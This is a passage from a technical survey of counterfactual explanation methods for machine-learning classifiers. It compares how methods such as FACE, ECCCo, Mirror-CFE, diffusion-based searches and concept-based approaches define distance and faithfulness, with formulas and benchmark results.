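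The same formula explains why the noise disappears. Suppose the data have a standard deviation of 1 along the manifold and 0.01 across it. The matrix then shrinks the part of the gradient that points off the manifold by a factor of 10,000 relative to the rest. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that for a well-trained flow this part tends to zero as the data's spread across the manifold shrinks. They tested this on points along a helix in three dimensions, where they could compute the distance from the manifold exactly. Across 1,000 successful searches of each kind, the counterfactuals' median distance from the helix was 2.34 for searches in input space and 0.01 for searches in latent space.

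A search over pixels and a search in a flow's latent space were each used to change the predicted label of face photographs from "not blond" to "blond". The pixel search produced adversarial examples that were on average 2.84 from their originals in pixel distance, while the latent search produced counterfactuals that were 19.10 away. In latent distance the order reversed, with averages of 474 for the adversarial examples and 138 for the counterfactuals. The latent search changed mainly the hair, and a simple classifier trained separately agreed with the new label more often for the counterfactuals than for the adversarial examples.

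Dombrowski and colleagues want counterfactuals to show how a network behaves on realistic data. This is sensible because a classifier in use mostly receives such data, and its owner may not care about a quirk that only an attacker would trigger. But realistic data can make a shortcut hard to detect. In the photographs that trained the watermark classifier, smiles and watermarks nearly always occur together. A generator trained on those photographs tends to add both, so the resulting image can't show which of them the classifier responded to. To find out, someone has to add a watermark to a serious face, but the manifold excludes images like that.

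Flows need too much memory for large images, so Dombrowski and colleagues use autoencoders or GANs instead. With these models, they can recover an image's latent code only approximately. One GAN failed to reproduce a person's arm, and its counterfactuals changed the background even more than its reconstructions did. In such cases, some of the difference between a photograph and its counterfactual comes from the generator reconstructing the photograph poorly.

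Straight-line distance in latent space probably also follows the data less well than its users hope. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) argues that ordinary decoders do not preserve the shape of the data, so a short path in latent space may still leave the manifold. It proposes measuring latent steps with a metric induced by the decoder. For a deterministic decoder, the usual such metric measures each step by how much it changes the decoded features, which would make (2.5, 2.5) the nearest flip in the example again. The paper uses a decoder that also models its own randomness, so that the search can avoid regions with little data.

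### Paths through crowded regions

*FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2020) measures distance along the data without a generator, using paths built from real records. It aims to avoid advice that nobody could follow, such as telling a low-skilled mortgage applicant to double their salary without first gaining skills. The counterfactual should lie in a dense region of the data, and so should the path to it, on the theory that other people have been at each intermediate point.

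The algorithm treats each record as a node in a network and links records that lie close together. A user can forbid certain links, such as those between people of different sexes. Each link between records $x_i$ and $x_j$ has a cost:

$$w_{ij} = -\log \hat p\!\left(\frac{x_i + x_j}{2}\right)\,\|x_i - x_j\|$$

Each step between records has a weight, which is its length multiplied by a penalty that grows as the estimated density $\hat p$ at its midpoint falls. The possible destinations are the records that the classifier accepts with enough confidence and that have enough neighbours. A standard shortest-path algorithm finds the path to one of them with the lowest total weight. Steps with a total length of 3 through a region of density 0.5 have a total weight of about 2.1, whereas a single step of length 1 through a region of density 0.01 has a weight of 4.6, so the record at the end of the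 longer path counts as closer.

FACE's definition of closeness is thoughtful as a basis for advice, though a path through different people's records is weak evidence that any one person could follow it. The definition is a very weak account of the model, because the classifier only determines which records can be destinations, and the rest of the calculation would be the same for any model. Suppose one lender looks only at income and another only at savings, but both accept the same recorded customers with enough confidence. FACE would give an applicant refused by both the same explanation for each decision.

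### Two draws from the same population

Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, derive a distance from a statistical assumption. The usual search treats the counterfactual as a point scattered around the original, wherever that happens to fall. They treat the original and the counterfactual as two related draws from the same population, with a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 setting how strongly they correlate. If the population has a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the squared distance becomes, up to a constant factor,

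$$d(x,x')^2 = (x'-m)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x'-m), \qquad m = (1-\alpha)\mu + \alpha x$$

This is a Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to changes in directions where the data vary a lot, as the latent distance of a linear generator does. Its new feature is the starting point $m$, which lies on the line between the average person and the original.

The distance $d(x,x)$ is then zero only if $x$ is average. Otherwise, some other input is closer to the applicant than the applicant's own record, which violates the centering condition that philosophers impose on similarity between worlds. Suppose the applicant has an income of £30,000 and savings of £20,000, and the lender refused them because double the income plus the savings fell short of £100,000. If the average customer earns £50,000 and has savings of £40,000, and $\alpha$ is 0.5, then $m$ is an income of £40,000 with savings of £30,000.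 The lender would accept $m$, so $m$ is the nearest counterfactual by this distance alone. The applicant hears that they needed £10,000 more of each, although the extra income alone would have been enough.

Williams and colleagues put their metric into several existing methods and ran them on four data sets. For each counterfactual, they counted how many of its five nearest neighbours in the data had the target label, and how many of its feature changes were redundant, meaning they can be undone without losing the target output. The cells below give the share of neighbours with the target label, then the number of redundant changes.

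| Method | Adult (incomes) | Home equity credit | Give Me Some Credit | Rice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' search with L2 | 6%, 4.9 | 11%, 1.8 | 29%, 7.6 | 18%, 2.5 |
| The same search with the new metric | 12%, 3.9 | 19%, 6.9 | 34%, 7.2 | 42%, 2.9 |
| FACE | 61%, 3.8 | 73%, 13.9 | 99%, 8.2 | 75%, 4.1 |
| C-CHVAE | 100%, 9.1 | 100%, not given | 100%, 9.4 | 50%, 2.3 |

The new metric always moved counterfactuals towards real examples of the target class. Its effect on redundant changes varied, and on the home equity data they nearly quadrupled. Williams and colleagues explain that the main direction in which those customers vary is of little use to the classifier, so the search has to move along minor directions. This alters many features, and only some of those changes help to change the output. FACE and C-CHVAE also made more redundant changes than the L2 search in most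 of the comparisons. Redundancy is an imperfect test of faithfulness, because it also rises when a counterfactual goes well past the decision boundary, but it detects changes that were not needed to alter the decision.

People don't necessarily mind such changes. Williams and colleagues asked survey participants which of two explanations they found more satisfying. In 430 comparisons about credit, participants cited greater detail as their main reason 28 times and fewer changes twice.

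### Diffusion models and a classifier with random weights

For photographs, the most realistic counterfactuals in the early 2020s came from diffusion models. Training adds random noise to images in many small steps, until nothing else is left, and teaches a network to undo each step. Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, describe how two methods, DiME and DVCE, turn such a model into a generator of counterfactuals:

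1. Add noise to the original image up to the halfway point, which preserves its rough layout and destroys the details.
2. Ask the diffusion model for an estimate of the clean image and run the classifier on that, because most classifiers have never trained on noisy images.
3. Remove a little noise, and at the same time shift the image in the direction that raises the classifier's confidence in the target class.
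4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no noise is left.

The result resembles the original mainly because the process starts halfway, although some versions also penalize pixel distance. None of these versions measures distance in a latent space. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) does use the latent spaces of large ready-made image generators to keep its search realistic.

DVCE adds a second helper model, a classifier trained to resist adversarial attacks, because an ordinary classifier's gradients are noisy. It uses the helper's gradient, adjusted to lie within 30 degrees of the explained classifier's gradient. Within that limit, the helper can still influence the image substantially.

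Väth and colleagues measured this influence on seven classifiers that differed widely in size, accuracy and robustness. Six were trained, and the seventh had random weights, so its gradients were uninformative. They took 50 photographs from each of six ImageNet classes, such as cheetah and mashed potato, and generated counterfactuals from each photograph for 11 target classes. They did this for every classifier, with and without the robust helper and with and without the estimate of the clean image, for a total of 92,400 images.

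The main results concern closely related targets, such as turning a cheetah into a leopard. None of the images made for the random classifier changed its output to the target class, yet five trained classifiers classified 14% to 23% of them as that class. When Väth and colleagues removed the robust helper's gradients, these figures fell to between 0% and 4%, so the target-class features had come from the helper.

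This is a strong version of the test of sensitivity to the model. As a fix, Väth and colleagues recommend rejecting any image that the explained classifier does not assign to the target class. This would have removed all of the random classifier's images.

The fix does not address the helper's influence on images that pass. With the helper, ConvNeXt, one of the most accurate of the seven classifiers, assigned 95% of its counterfactuals to the target class, and four other trained classifiers agreed in 28% to 54% of cases. Without the helper, ConvNeXt still assigned 83% to the target class, but the others agreed in only 1% to 20% of cases. The other classifiers' agreement therefore depended mostly on the helper, while ConvNeXt's own classification depended on it little. The diffusion model did not prevent adversarial examples on its own.

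Väth and colleagues interpret low agreement among the other classifiers as a sign that most of the explained classifiers rely on features with little relevance to the class, which should reduce people's trust in them. If so, the helper makes the explanation more attractive by hiding this reliance, which users should know about.

### Moving past the classifier's boundary

Later methods require less from the classifier. *LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses flow matching, which trains a network to give the velocity at which each point should move so that one distribution gradually turns into another. Its flow connects random noise with the latent codes of images and is conditioned on the label the classifier gave each image. Running the flow backwards under the current label removes information about the class from the code and keeps the rest, such as handwriting style. Running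 it forwards under the target label then adds the new class. The method repeats this in small steps until the classifier's label changes.

The classifier supplies only labels, not gradients, so a human annotator could take its place. On handwritten digits, the counterfactuals reached the target label 98.7% of the time, compared with 82.8% for a gradient search using the same VAE.

Cao and colleagues also offer "reliable" counterfactuals, which continue past the classifier's boundary towards the true boundary between the classes. They tested both kinds on photographs of galaxies, using a weak classifier trained on a fifth of the data, which was 81.1% accurate. Adding a full set of its ordinary counterfactuals to the training data, labelled with their target classes, reduced accuracy to 79.7%. Adding the reliable ones instead raised it to 82.4%. They explain that the ordinary counterfactuals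 lie on the weak classifier's boundary, which is partly in the wrong place.

The reliable counterfactuals are thus better examples of galaxies, which makes them worse evidence about the classifier. An ordinary counterfactual that the classifier misclassifies as a round galaxy shows where its rule is wrong. If the changes continue until the galaxy really is round, the explanation no longer shows that mistake.

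*CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that changes an image's pixels directly to move it from one class to another. The method uses latent distance only during training. It groups training images by the classifier's predictions, pairs each image with the target-class image in a small batch that has the nearest VAE code, and trains a flow to turn the first image into the second. An extra loss rewards changes in the classifier's output. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, every counterfactual reached the target class.

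When Sevellec and colleagues removed the extra loss, 68.9% of the images still flipped the classifier's output. They had used the classifier's predictions to sort the training images but hadn't used its gradients, so about two thirds of the flips required only learning what each class looks like. In most of the examples they show, the label changes early on the path, and the remaining steps make the new image more convincing. A user who sees only the final image can't tell the change that flipped the output from the changes that came after it.

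Sevellec and colleagues write that a counterfactual method "should not depend on the specific classifier it explains". It is reasonable to ask that one method work for many classifiers, but the counterfactuals themselves must depend on the classifier, or they explain nothing about it. When the researchers substituted a less accurate version of the classifier (86.3%, down from 94.8%), CounterFlow again succeeded every time, and the images were about as realistic as before. Those overall scores don't measure whether the individual images changed along with the classifier.

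### Counterfactuals without a classifier

*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) generates counterfactuals without the classifier. It starts with two sets of medical images, such as brain scans with and without tumours, and a GAN trained on both. Another network splits each image's latent code into a common part, for features found in both sets, and a salient part, for features specific to one set. During training, one adversarial network predicts from the common part which set an image came from, and others predict the salient part from the common part. The splitting network is trained to make all these predictions fail. To produce a counterfactual, the method keeps a scan's common part and replaces its salient part with that of a scan from the other set.

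They generate the images without a classifier because a classifier's guidance can produce changes that match its own faults, such as sensitivity to shortcuts and poorly calibrated confidence, instead of realistic differences between the classes. They used a separately trained classifier only to evaluate the results. It gave the intended label to 95.3% of the scans with tumours added and 91.4% of those with tumours removed, compared with 94.7% and 74.1% for DiME. The new method's images were also the most realistic of those compared, and each took a quarter of a second to make.

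These images explain the difference between two collections of scans. That may be useful to a doctor who wants to see what a tumour would look like in a particular brain. But the images would be identical for a classifier that detects tumours, one that detects the brand of scanner, and one with random weights. He and Gori treat a classifier's shortcuts as contamination, but someone explaining the classifier needs to find them.

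Removing the classifier doesn't keep shortcuts out of the images. If most of the scans with tumours came from one hospital and carried its mark, the mark would help distinguish the two sets, so the method would probably put it in the salient part along with the tumour. He and Gori acknowledge that, without strong assumptions, the data do not determine a unique split and the method cannot discover causes.

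Such images could still serve as test cases. If a swap removes a tumour and a hospital's classifier still reports one, the hospital learns something about its classifier, provided someone has checked what else the swap changed.

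## Distance in the classifier's own representation

A distance between images can also be defined using the classifier being explained. In most image classifiers, an encoder that makes up nearly all of the network turns the image $x$ into a list of numbers $z = F(x)$, called the feature vector. The last layer computes a score for each class, called a logit, as a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest logit. The image affects the decision only through $z$, so it is natural to count two images as close when their feature vectors are close.

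This distance doesn't rely on coordinates from a separately trained generator, but it does nothing to discourage irrelevant changes. Suppose the watermark classifier's encoder discards all information about the face. Adding a smile to a photograph then leaves $z$ unchanged, so adding a watermark and adding a watermark with a smile are equally close to the original. Pixel distance would at least count the smile as an extra change. Requiring the smallest change was originally meant to exclude changes that make no difference to the model, but this distance doesn't penalize them because they don't affect the feature vector.

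### The nearest flip in the last layer

The nearest flip has an exact formula in the last layer. Let $w$ be the target class's weights minus the source class's weights, and $b$ the target's constant minus the source's. The target's logit exceeds the source's by $w^\top z + b$. The boundary between the two classes is the hyperplane where this gap is zero, the many-dimensional counterpart of the first lender's straight line.

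The shortest route from a point to a hyperplane is perpendicular to it, which here means along $w$. Moving $z$ by $\mu w$ changes the gap by $\mu\|w\|^2$, so closing the gap takes $\mu = -(w^\top z + b)/\|w\|^2$. This leads to the projection $z_p$, and going the same distance again leads to the reflection $z_r$:

$$z_p = z - \frac{w^\top z + b}{\|w\|^2}\,w, \qquad z_r = z - 2\,\frac{w^\top z + b}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

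The two classes tie at the projection. At the reflection, the gap between them is as large as it was at the start but has the opposite sign, so the classes have swapped probabilities.

We can apply this to the lender's rule by treating income and savings as the feature vector. The refused applicant is two points short of the threshold. The projection raises income by £8,000 and savings by £4,000, the same changes as in the L2 counterfactual. The reflection doubles both changes and ends two points above the threshold. If the gap is a difference between logits, the probability of acceptance rises from 12% to 50% at the projection and 88% at the reflection.

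The projection also depends on the features' units, because it uses L2 distance. Suppose the gap is $z_1 + z_2 - 2$ and both features are zero, so that the nearest flip raises each feature by 1. An engineer could change the encoder to make the second feature ten times as large, and divide its weight in the last layer by ten. The network's output would stay the same for every image, but the nearest flip would now raise the first feature by 1.98 and the second by only 0.02 in its old units. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different nearest flips if they scale their features differently.

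The projection may also not be the feature vector of any image. In the ResNets that many image classifiers use, each entry of the feature vector is an average of non-negative values, but moving in a straight line along $w$ can make entries negative.

The last layer alone can matter a great deal. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) kept pretrained encoders fixed and varied only the linear classifier on top. Predictive performance stayed about the same, but the results of a standard counterfactual search changed. They attribute the variation to the combination of how near the boundary lies to the data and whether there are data in the region where the prediction changes. Counterfactuals in this space are therefore sensitive to differences between equally accurate models, as faithful ones should be.

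### Mirror-CFE

Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, turn this geometry into images. Their method, Mirror-CFE, treats the boundary as a mirror and uses a step factor $k$ to mark positions on the line from the original to its reflection:

$$z_k = z - 2k\,\frac{w^\top z + b}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

The original is at $k = 0$, the projection at $k = 0.5$ and the reflection at $k = 1$. Any point with $0.5 < k \le 1$ counts as a counterfactual. The formula printed in the paper divides by the length of $w$ only once, which is correct only if that length is 1. With more than two classes, a third class can interfere, so a numerical search is used to find a point where the source and target logits have swapped and the others are unchanged.

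People can't look at a feature vector, so Chowdhury and colleagues train a generator to turn feature vectors into images, keeping the classifier's weights fixed. The classifier should give the generated image the same probabilities and nearly the same feature vector as the intended point $z_k$. A second network, which learns to tell real images from generated ones, should classify the generated image as real. Given the feature vector of a real image, the generator should reproduce that image.

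Chowdhury and colleagues found that the usual penalty on the pixel distance between the original and the counterfactual led the generator to produce adversarial examples, images that looked like the original but carried imperceptible noise that changed the class. This happened even though the training also rewarded realism.

They replaced the penalty with one that compares ratios of distances. Let $x_s$ be the original, $x_k$ the counterfactual and $x_t$ any real image of the target class. The generator should keep

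$$\frac{|x_k - x_t|}{|x_s - x_k|} \approx \frac{\|z_k - z_t\|}{\|z_s - z_k\|}$$

to within 20%. If the counterfactual's feature vector is twice as far from that of a real 9 as from that of the original 4, its pixels should also be about twice as far from the 9 as from the 4. This is how distances in the classifier's representation come to shape the image. The measured benefit was small, however. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, leaving out the ratio loss hardly affected pixel distance, realism or validity. The clearest difference was at the reflection, where 96% of the images had the target class after blurring with the loss and 92% without it.

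They blur the images to test for adversarial examples, because blurring should remove faint noise and any label change that depends on it. The table compares the first image to change the label along Mirror-CFE's path with the results of C3LT, a method that transforms codes in a generator's latent space. Each cell lists the Mirror-CFE value first, then the C3LT value.

| Data set and example of a change | Valid | Valid after blurring | Pixel distance (L1) |
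|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 4 to 9 | 100%, 100% | 99%, 79% | 0.16, 0.17 |
| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirt to pullover | 99%, 100% | 99%, 87% | 0.12, 0.32 |
| Blood cells, lymphocyte to erythroblast | 99%, 99% | 99%, 99% | 0.05, 0.16 |
| Faces, closed mouth to slightly open | 94%, 100% | 87%, 81% | 0.08, 0.21 |

Mirror-CFE made smaller changes on all four data sets, and blurring undid fewer of its flips on three of them. But the blur test is poor at detecting adversarial changes. Chowdhury and colleagues judge the first flip they show for blood cells to be adversarial, along with most of those for Fashion-MNIST (the exception is a T-shirt that gains sleeves). Yet 99% of the first flips on both data sets passed the test, as did 99% of the blood-cell images from PGD, a standard adversarial attack.

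As $k$ increases towards 1, the images look less adversarial and show more of the target class. But the closest flips are just past 0.5, so the nearest flip in the classifier's representation has much the same problem as the nearest flip in pixels. This is expected, because an adversarial example moves the feature vector across the same hyperplane. If faint noise and a redrawn digit move $z$ to the same point, distance in $z$ can't distinguish them.

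### The way back to pixels

Whether a person sees noise or a redrawn digit therefore depends on the generator. Chowdhury and colleagues argue that Mirror-CFE is faithful because it uses only the classifier to encode images and determine their class. But the generator is still a helper model. Many different images can have almost the same feature vector, and the generator's training on real images determines which of them it produces.

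The feature vector also contains too little detail to rebuild a large image, and the first results on larger images were blurry or artificial. Chowdhury and colleagues solved this by passing information from the encoder's earlier layers to the generator as well. They also computed a heat-map from the last layer's weights and confined the changes to regions it marks as important for the source or target class. On the face images, removing this restriction spread the changes across the whole picture and reduced validity from 94% to 78%.

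The restriction probably makes the explanations more faithful as well. For the watermark classifier, the heat-map should mark the corner where the watermark goes. That would stop the generator from adding a smile just because smiles and watermarks usually occur together in its training photographs. A generator such as REVISE's, which works from a separate latent space, has no similar safeguard.

To measure faithfulness, Chowdhury and colleagues run each generated image through the classifier and compare its features and confidence with the intended ones. On the digits, clothes and blood cells, the average difference in confidence was between 1.4 and 2.4 percentage points. This check is stricter than validity because it requires a particular confidence rather than just a new label. But an image would also pass if invisible noise had moved its features to the intended point, so the check can't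 show that the visible change affected the classifier. Planting a known feature such as a watermark would be a better test.

### A class distribution in the logits

A boundary separates two classes but doesn't show what a typical member of either looks like. Altmeyer and colleagues base their notion of faithfulness on what is typical under the model. In their example of a 9 turned into a 7, three methods produced valid but very different images: the search of Wachter and colleagues, REVISE, and a method by Schut and colleagues that greedily changes pixels to make the classifier more certain.

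Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual $x'$ faithful if it follows the distribution $p_\theta(x \mid y^+)$, which is the distribution of inputs in the target class $y^+$ according to the model's parameters $\theta$. An ordinary classifier learns only to predict labels from inputs, so it is not obvious that it has such a distribution. Grathwohl and colleagues showed how to define one in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019). If $f_\theta(x)[y^+]$ is the target's logit, then

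$$E_\theta(x \mid y^+) = -f_\theta(x)[y^+], \qquad p_\theta(x \mid y^+) \propto e^{-E_\theta(x \mid y^+)}$$

An image with a higher logit for "7" has a lower energy $E_\theta$ and is more typical of the model's sevens.

Altmeyer and colleagues draw samples from this distribution by a procedure called Langevin dynamics. It starts from a random input and repeatedly takes a step that lowers the energy, adding some random noise $r_j$ each time:

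$$x_{j+1} = x_j - \frac{\epsilon_j^2}{2}\,\nabla_x E_\theta(x_j \mid y^+) + \epsilon_j r_j$$

With enough sufficiently small steps, the results follow the model's distribution. Altmeyer and colleagues take 500 steps and, as is common, set the step size and the noise separately. For their step size, the formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4, but they use 0.01. The procedure therefore mostly lowers the energy, and its results are probably closer to the lowest-energy inputs than to a fair sample from the distribution.

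A counterfactual's unfaithfulness is its average distance from these samples. Implausibility is the same average taken over real examples of the target class.

### The objective and the benchmarks

The method that Altmeyer and colleagues propose, ECCCo, adds two penalties to the usual search:

$$\min_{x'}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(x'), y^+\big) + \lambda_1\, d(x,x') + \lambda_2\, E_\theta(x' \mid y^+) + \lambda_3\, \Omega(x')$$

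The first two terms are a prediction loss and a distance from the original in raw features, as in the search of Wachter and colleagues. The third term favours inputs that are typical of the target class according to the model. The last term, $\Omega$, uses conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to find the set of labels that could reasonably apply to an input. $\Omega$ penalizes large sets because they mean more uncertainty. The method uses no separate generative model. A variant called ECCCo+ searches along the main directions in which the data vary.

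The energy term can move a counterfactual far from the original. If the logit for acceptance is the first lender's score, the energy falls without limit as income rises, so the model treats accepted applicants as more typical the richer they are. With an L1 distance and equal weights on the distance and the energy, another £10,000 of income always lowers the energy by more than it adds to the distance, so the search never converges. Altmeyer and colleagues report that ECCCo sometimes overshoots in this way unless it is properly regularized.

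They compared ECCCo with other methods on several models and data sets. The results below are for California house prices and MNIST digits. An ensemble averages the outputs of five networks, and a joint energy model is a network trained both to classify inputs and to generate realistic ones. Lower numbers are better in the first two columns of results. The last column gives the L1 distance from the original, averaged over all counterfactuals, including invalid ones.

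| Model | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing, ordinary ensemble | ECCCo | **3.69** | 1.94 | 4.77 |
| | REVISE | 3.96 | **0.58** | 5.42 |
| | Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 | 1.13 | **1.05** |
| Housing, ensemble of joint energy models | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 | 2.28 |
| | REVISE | **1.39** | **0.59** | 5.29 |
| | Wachter and colleagues | 1.71 | 0.99 | **1.23** |
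| MNIST, one ordinary network | ECCCo | **0.243** | 0.420 | 131 |
| | REVISE | 0.248 | **0.301** | 224 |
| | Wachter and colleagues | 0.247 | 0.344 | **40** |

The plausibility of ECCCo's counterfactuals depends heavily on the model. On the housing data, they were less plausible than those from Wachter and colleagues' method for the ordinary ensemble, but more plausible for the joint energy models. REVISE's counterfactuals were about equally plausible for both, since its VAE keeps them realistic whatever the classifier has learned. Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that ECCCo gives plausible counterfactuals if and only if the model has learned plausible ones. The results are good evidence that ECCCo is sensitive to the model, and an implausible counterfactual from it can be a useful warning about what the model has learned.

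In these results, more faithful counterfactuals tend to be farther from the original inputs. For the ordinary housing ensemble, ECCCo's counterfactuals were more than four times as far from the originals as those of Wachter and colleagues. This follows largely from the definition of faithfulness, because an input that has only just crossed the boundary is rarely typical of the class on the other side. The smallest change that flips the output therefore usually doesn't produce a faithful counterfactual.

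ECCCo still needs the distance term, because the energy can't rule out a change that the model ignores, such as adding a smile to a face in the case of the watermark classifier.

### What the score measures

ECCCo's good scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the method optimizes nearly the same thing that the score measures. The search lowers the counterfactual's energy, and the score is the distance to samples that the sampler reached by lowering their energy. For the ordinary housing ensemble, removing the energy term gave an unfaithfulness of 4.03, practically the same as for the search of Wachter and colleagues, while removing the conformal term gave 3.70. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the energy term. The benchmarks show that ECCCo reaches inputs the model scores as typical, but they don't test whether it recovers a feature the model is known to rely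 on.

The score is itself a distance, so it also depends on which distance is chosen. On tabular data it is L2, which depends on the units of the features, and Altmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the distance has to suit the data. On images they use structural dissimilarity, and the scores for the ordinary MNIST network in the table differ by at most 0.005, or about 2%. ECCCo's advantage is statistically clear because the scores barely vary between runs, but its size is negligible. The original example was meant to show that an almost unchanged 9 and a realistic 7 can't be equally faithful, yet the methods that produced them score 0.247 and 0.248.

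A deeper problem is that a classifier's predictions don't determine its energy. Suppose its two logits are 2 and 0 for one image and 5 and 3 for another. Only the difference between the logits affects the predicted probabilities, so the classifier gives both images an 88% probability of belonging to the first class. But the second image's logit for that class is three units higher, so it counts as about 20 times as typical of the class. In ordinary training, the loss also depends only on the differences, so nothing directly controls the overall level of the logits. Grathwohl and colleagues point out this freedom in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* and use it to train classifiers that also model their inputs.

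Two classifiers that give identical probabilities for every image can therefore have different "learned" class distributions, and a counterfactual could be faithful to one but not the other. This is a serious objection if faithfulness concerns how a model reaches its decisions. The objection is much weaker for joint energy models, because their training does control the level of the logits.

### Training the model to have better counterfactuals

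*Counterfactual Training* accepts ECCCo's definition and changes the model so that faithful counterfactuals become plausible. During training, the method takes some of the training inputs, picks a random target class for each, and searches for counterfactuals against the current model. It then adjusts the weights to minimize

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \lambda_{\text{div}}\big[E_\theta(x^+ \mid y^+) - E_\theta(x' \mid y^+)\big] + \lambda_{\text{adv}}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x'_{\text{early}}), y\big)$$

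plus a penalty that keeps the energies from growing too large. The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second lowers the energy of a real example $x^+$ of the target class and raises that of the finished counterfactual $x'$, so the model learns to treat the real example as the more typical. The third takes an unfinished counterfactual, in which no feature has yet changed by more than a set amount, and trains the model to keep giving it the original label.

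The method can also protect a feature that people can't change, such as age, by ignoring differences in that feature when it compares counterfactuals with real examples. This pushes the model to rely more on the other features.

In tests on nine data sets, with ECCCo supplying the counterfactuals, implausibility fell by an average of 15.6% when measured as the average distance to real examples, and by 25.3% when measured by comparing the whole distribution of counterfactuals with that of real examples. On the distance measure, it fell by 59% for an artificial data set of concentric circles, by about 10% for the housing data and two credit data sets, and by 6% for MNIST, but did not fall significantly for a census data set on incomes. On the distribution measure, the MNIST result was too noisy to interpret.

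Protecting features reduced the distance to a valid counterfactual by 18.5% on average, but increased it by 18% on one credit data set and 35% on MNIST. Searches also failed more often on some data sets, and on the census records the share that reached the target class fell from 99% to 68%. *Counterfactual Training* explains that the method removes nearby but implausible counterfactuals, which leaves fewer to find. The trained models were also much more robust to adversarial attacks and lost little ordinary accuracy on most data sets.

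Comparing the counterfactuals used in training provides some independent support for ECCCo. Training with ECCCo's counterfactuals generally improved plausibility the most, while training with REVISE's often improved it less and sometimes made it worse. The paper's explanation is that a model can't learn much from counterfactuals that depend largely on a separate VAE. If a counterfactual exposes something wrong in what the model has learned, correcting it should improve the model, and checking for that improvement is a more practical test than measuring distance to the model's own samples. However, the main evaluation also used ECCCo to generate the test counterfactuals, which may have favoured models trained with it.

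The new training also gives the energy a clearer meaning, because it explicitly makes real examples more typical than counterfactuals. It worked even when applied only in the second half of training, so a lender might be able to improve an existing network by retraining it. However, the counterfactuals would then explain only the retrained network.

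## Distance counted in human-readable attributes

The feature vector inside a classifier is a list of numbers without names, so someone still has to turn its nearest flip into an image or a sentence. Another approach starts from the names. Take a list of attributes, such as "smiling", "wears glasses" and "has a watermark", and let $a_k(x)$ be the amount of the $k$-th attribute in image $x$. The attribute distance between two images is

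$$d(x,x') = \sum_k w_k\,|a_k(x)-a_k(x')|$$

If every attribute is either present or absent and every weight $w_k$ is 1, this distance is the number of attributes that differ, which is L0 applied to attributes. *FCx* (2026) minimizes L0 over an input's features to make its explanations easier to interpret. For images, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* recommends changing only one concept per counterfactual.

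For the watermark classifier, this distance rules out a needless smile, because adding one along with the watermark raises the count from 1 to 2. But faint noise that triggers the watermark detector changes no attribute, so its distance is 0. If the search could alter pixels freely, an attribute distance would therefore rank adversarial examples closest. Methods avoid this by considering only edits that act through attributes. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) defines a counterfactual this way, as an edit that changes a small set of human-defined concepts and keeps all other attributes fixed.

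As with L0 on the lender's form, the count depends on which attributes are listed. Growing a beard is one change if the list contains "beard", and three if it contains "moustache", "goatee" and "sideburns" instead.

### Labels, directions and generators

The simplest way to get attributes is to have people label images. CelebA, a collection of 200,000 photographs of celebrities, comes with labels for 40 yes-or-no attributes. A counterfactual is a new image that nobody has labelled, so researchers train a network on the existing labels and use it to detect the attributes in the new image. Bender and colleagues (2025) used the 40 outputs of such a network as the ground truth about each face.

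Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou instead look for attributes inside the classifier. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, explain mistakes such as a zebra that a network labels "African hunting dog". Their method, CCE, works as follows:

1. For each concept, such as stripes, collect 100 images that show it and 100 that don't.
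2. Compute the classifier's feature vectors for these images and fit a hyperplane that separates the two groups. The direction perpendicular to it represents the concept.
3. Scale the direction so that one unit is the largest amount of the concept in the images used to learn it.
4. Search for the mixture of concepts that corrects the label of the misclassified image.

The search minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}\big(y,\; t(b(x) + w\tilde C)\big) + \alpha\,|w|_1 + \beta\,|w|_2$$

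Here $b$ is the part of the network that computes the feature vector, $t$ is the part that turns it into a prediction, $\tilde C$ holds the concept directions, and $w$ is the amount of each to add. The penalty on $|w|_1$ is a weighted attribute distance. Limits on $w$ prevent the search from adding a concept that is already in the image or removing one that is absent.

Abid and colleagues tested CCE on 20 networks with planted shortcuts, such as a network whose training images showed dogs only in snow. CCE ranked the planted concept in its top three for 95% of the misclassified images. For control networks without the shortcut, the figure was 4% on the same images, so the explanations depended on the model.

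StylEx, a method from *Explaining in Style* (2021), needs no list of concepts. It trains an image generator together with an encoder that lets the generator reconstruct real photographs. The training penalizes differences between the classifier's output on a reconstruction and on the original, so the generator has to preserve the details the classifier uses. A search then changes each of the generator's "style" coordinates in turn and keeps the one with the largest average effect on the classifier. It sets aside the images explained by that coordinate and repeats the process on the rest. People name the coordinates afterwards by looking at what changes.

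The table gives the share of images that flipped after StylEx changed at most ten coordinates.

| Classifier | Generator trained without the classifier | Generator trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0% | 100% |

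Including the classifier made almost no difference for faces, but it was essential for retinas because the ordinary generator produced only healthy eyes and could not show the disease.

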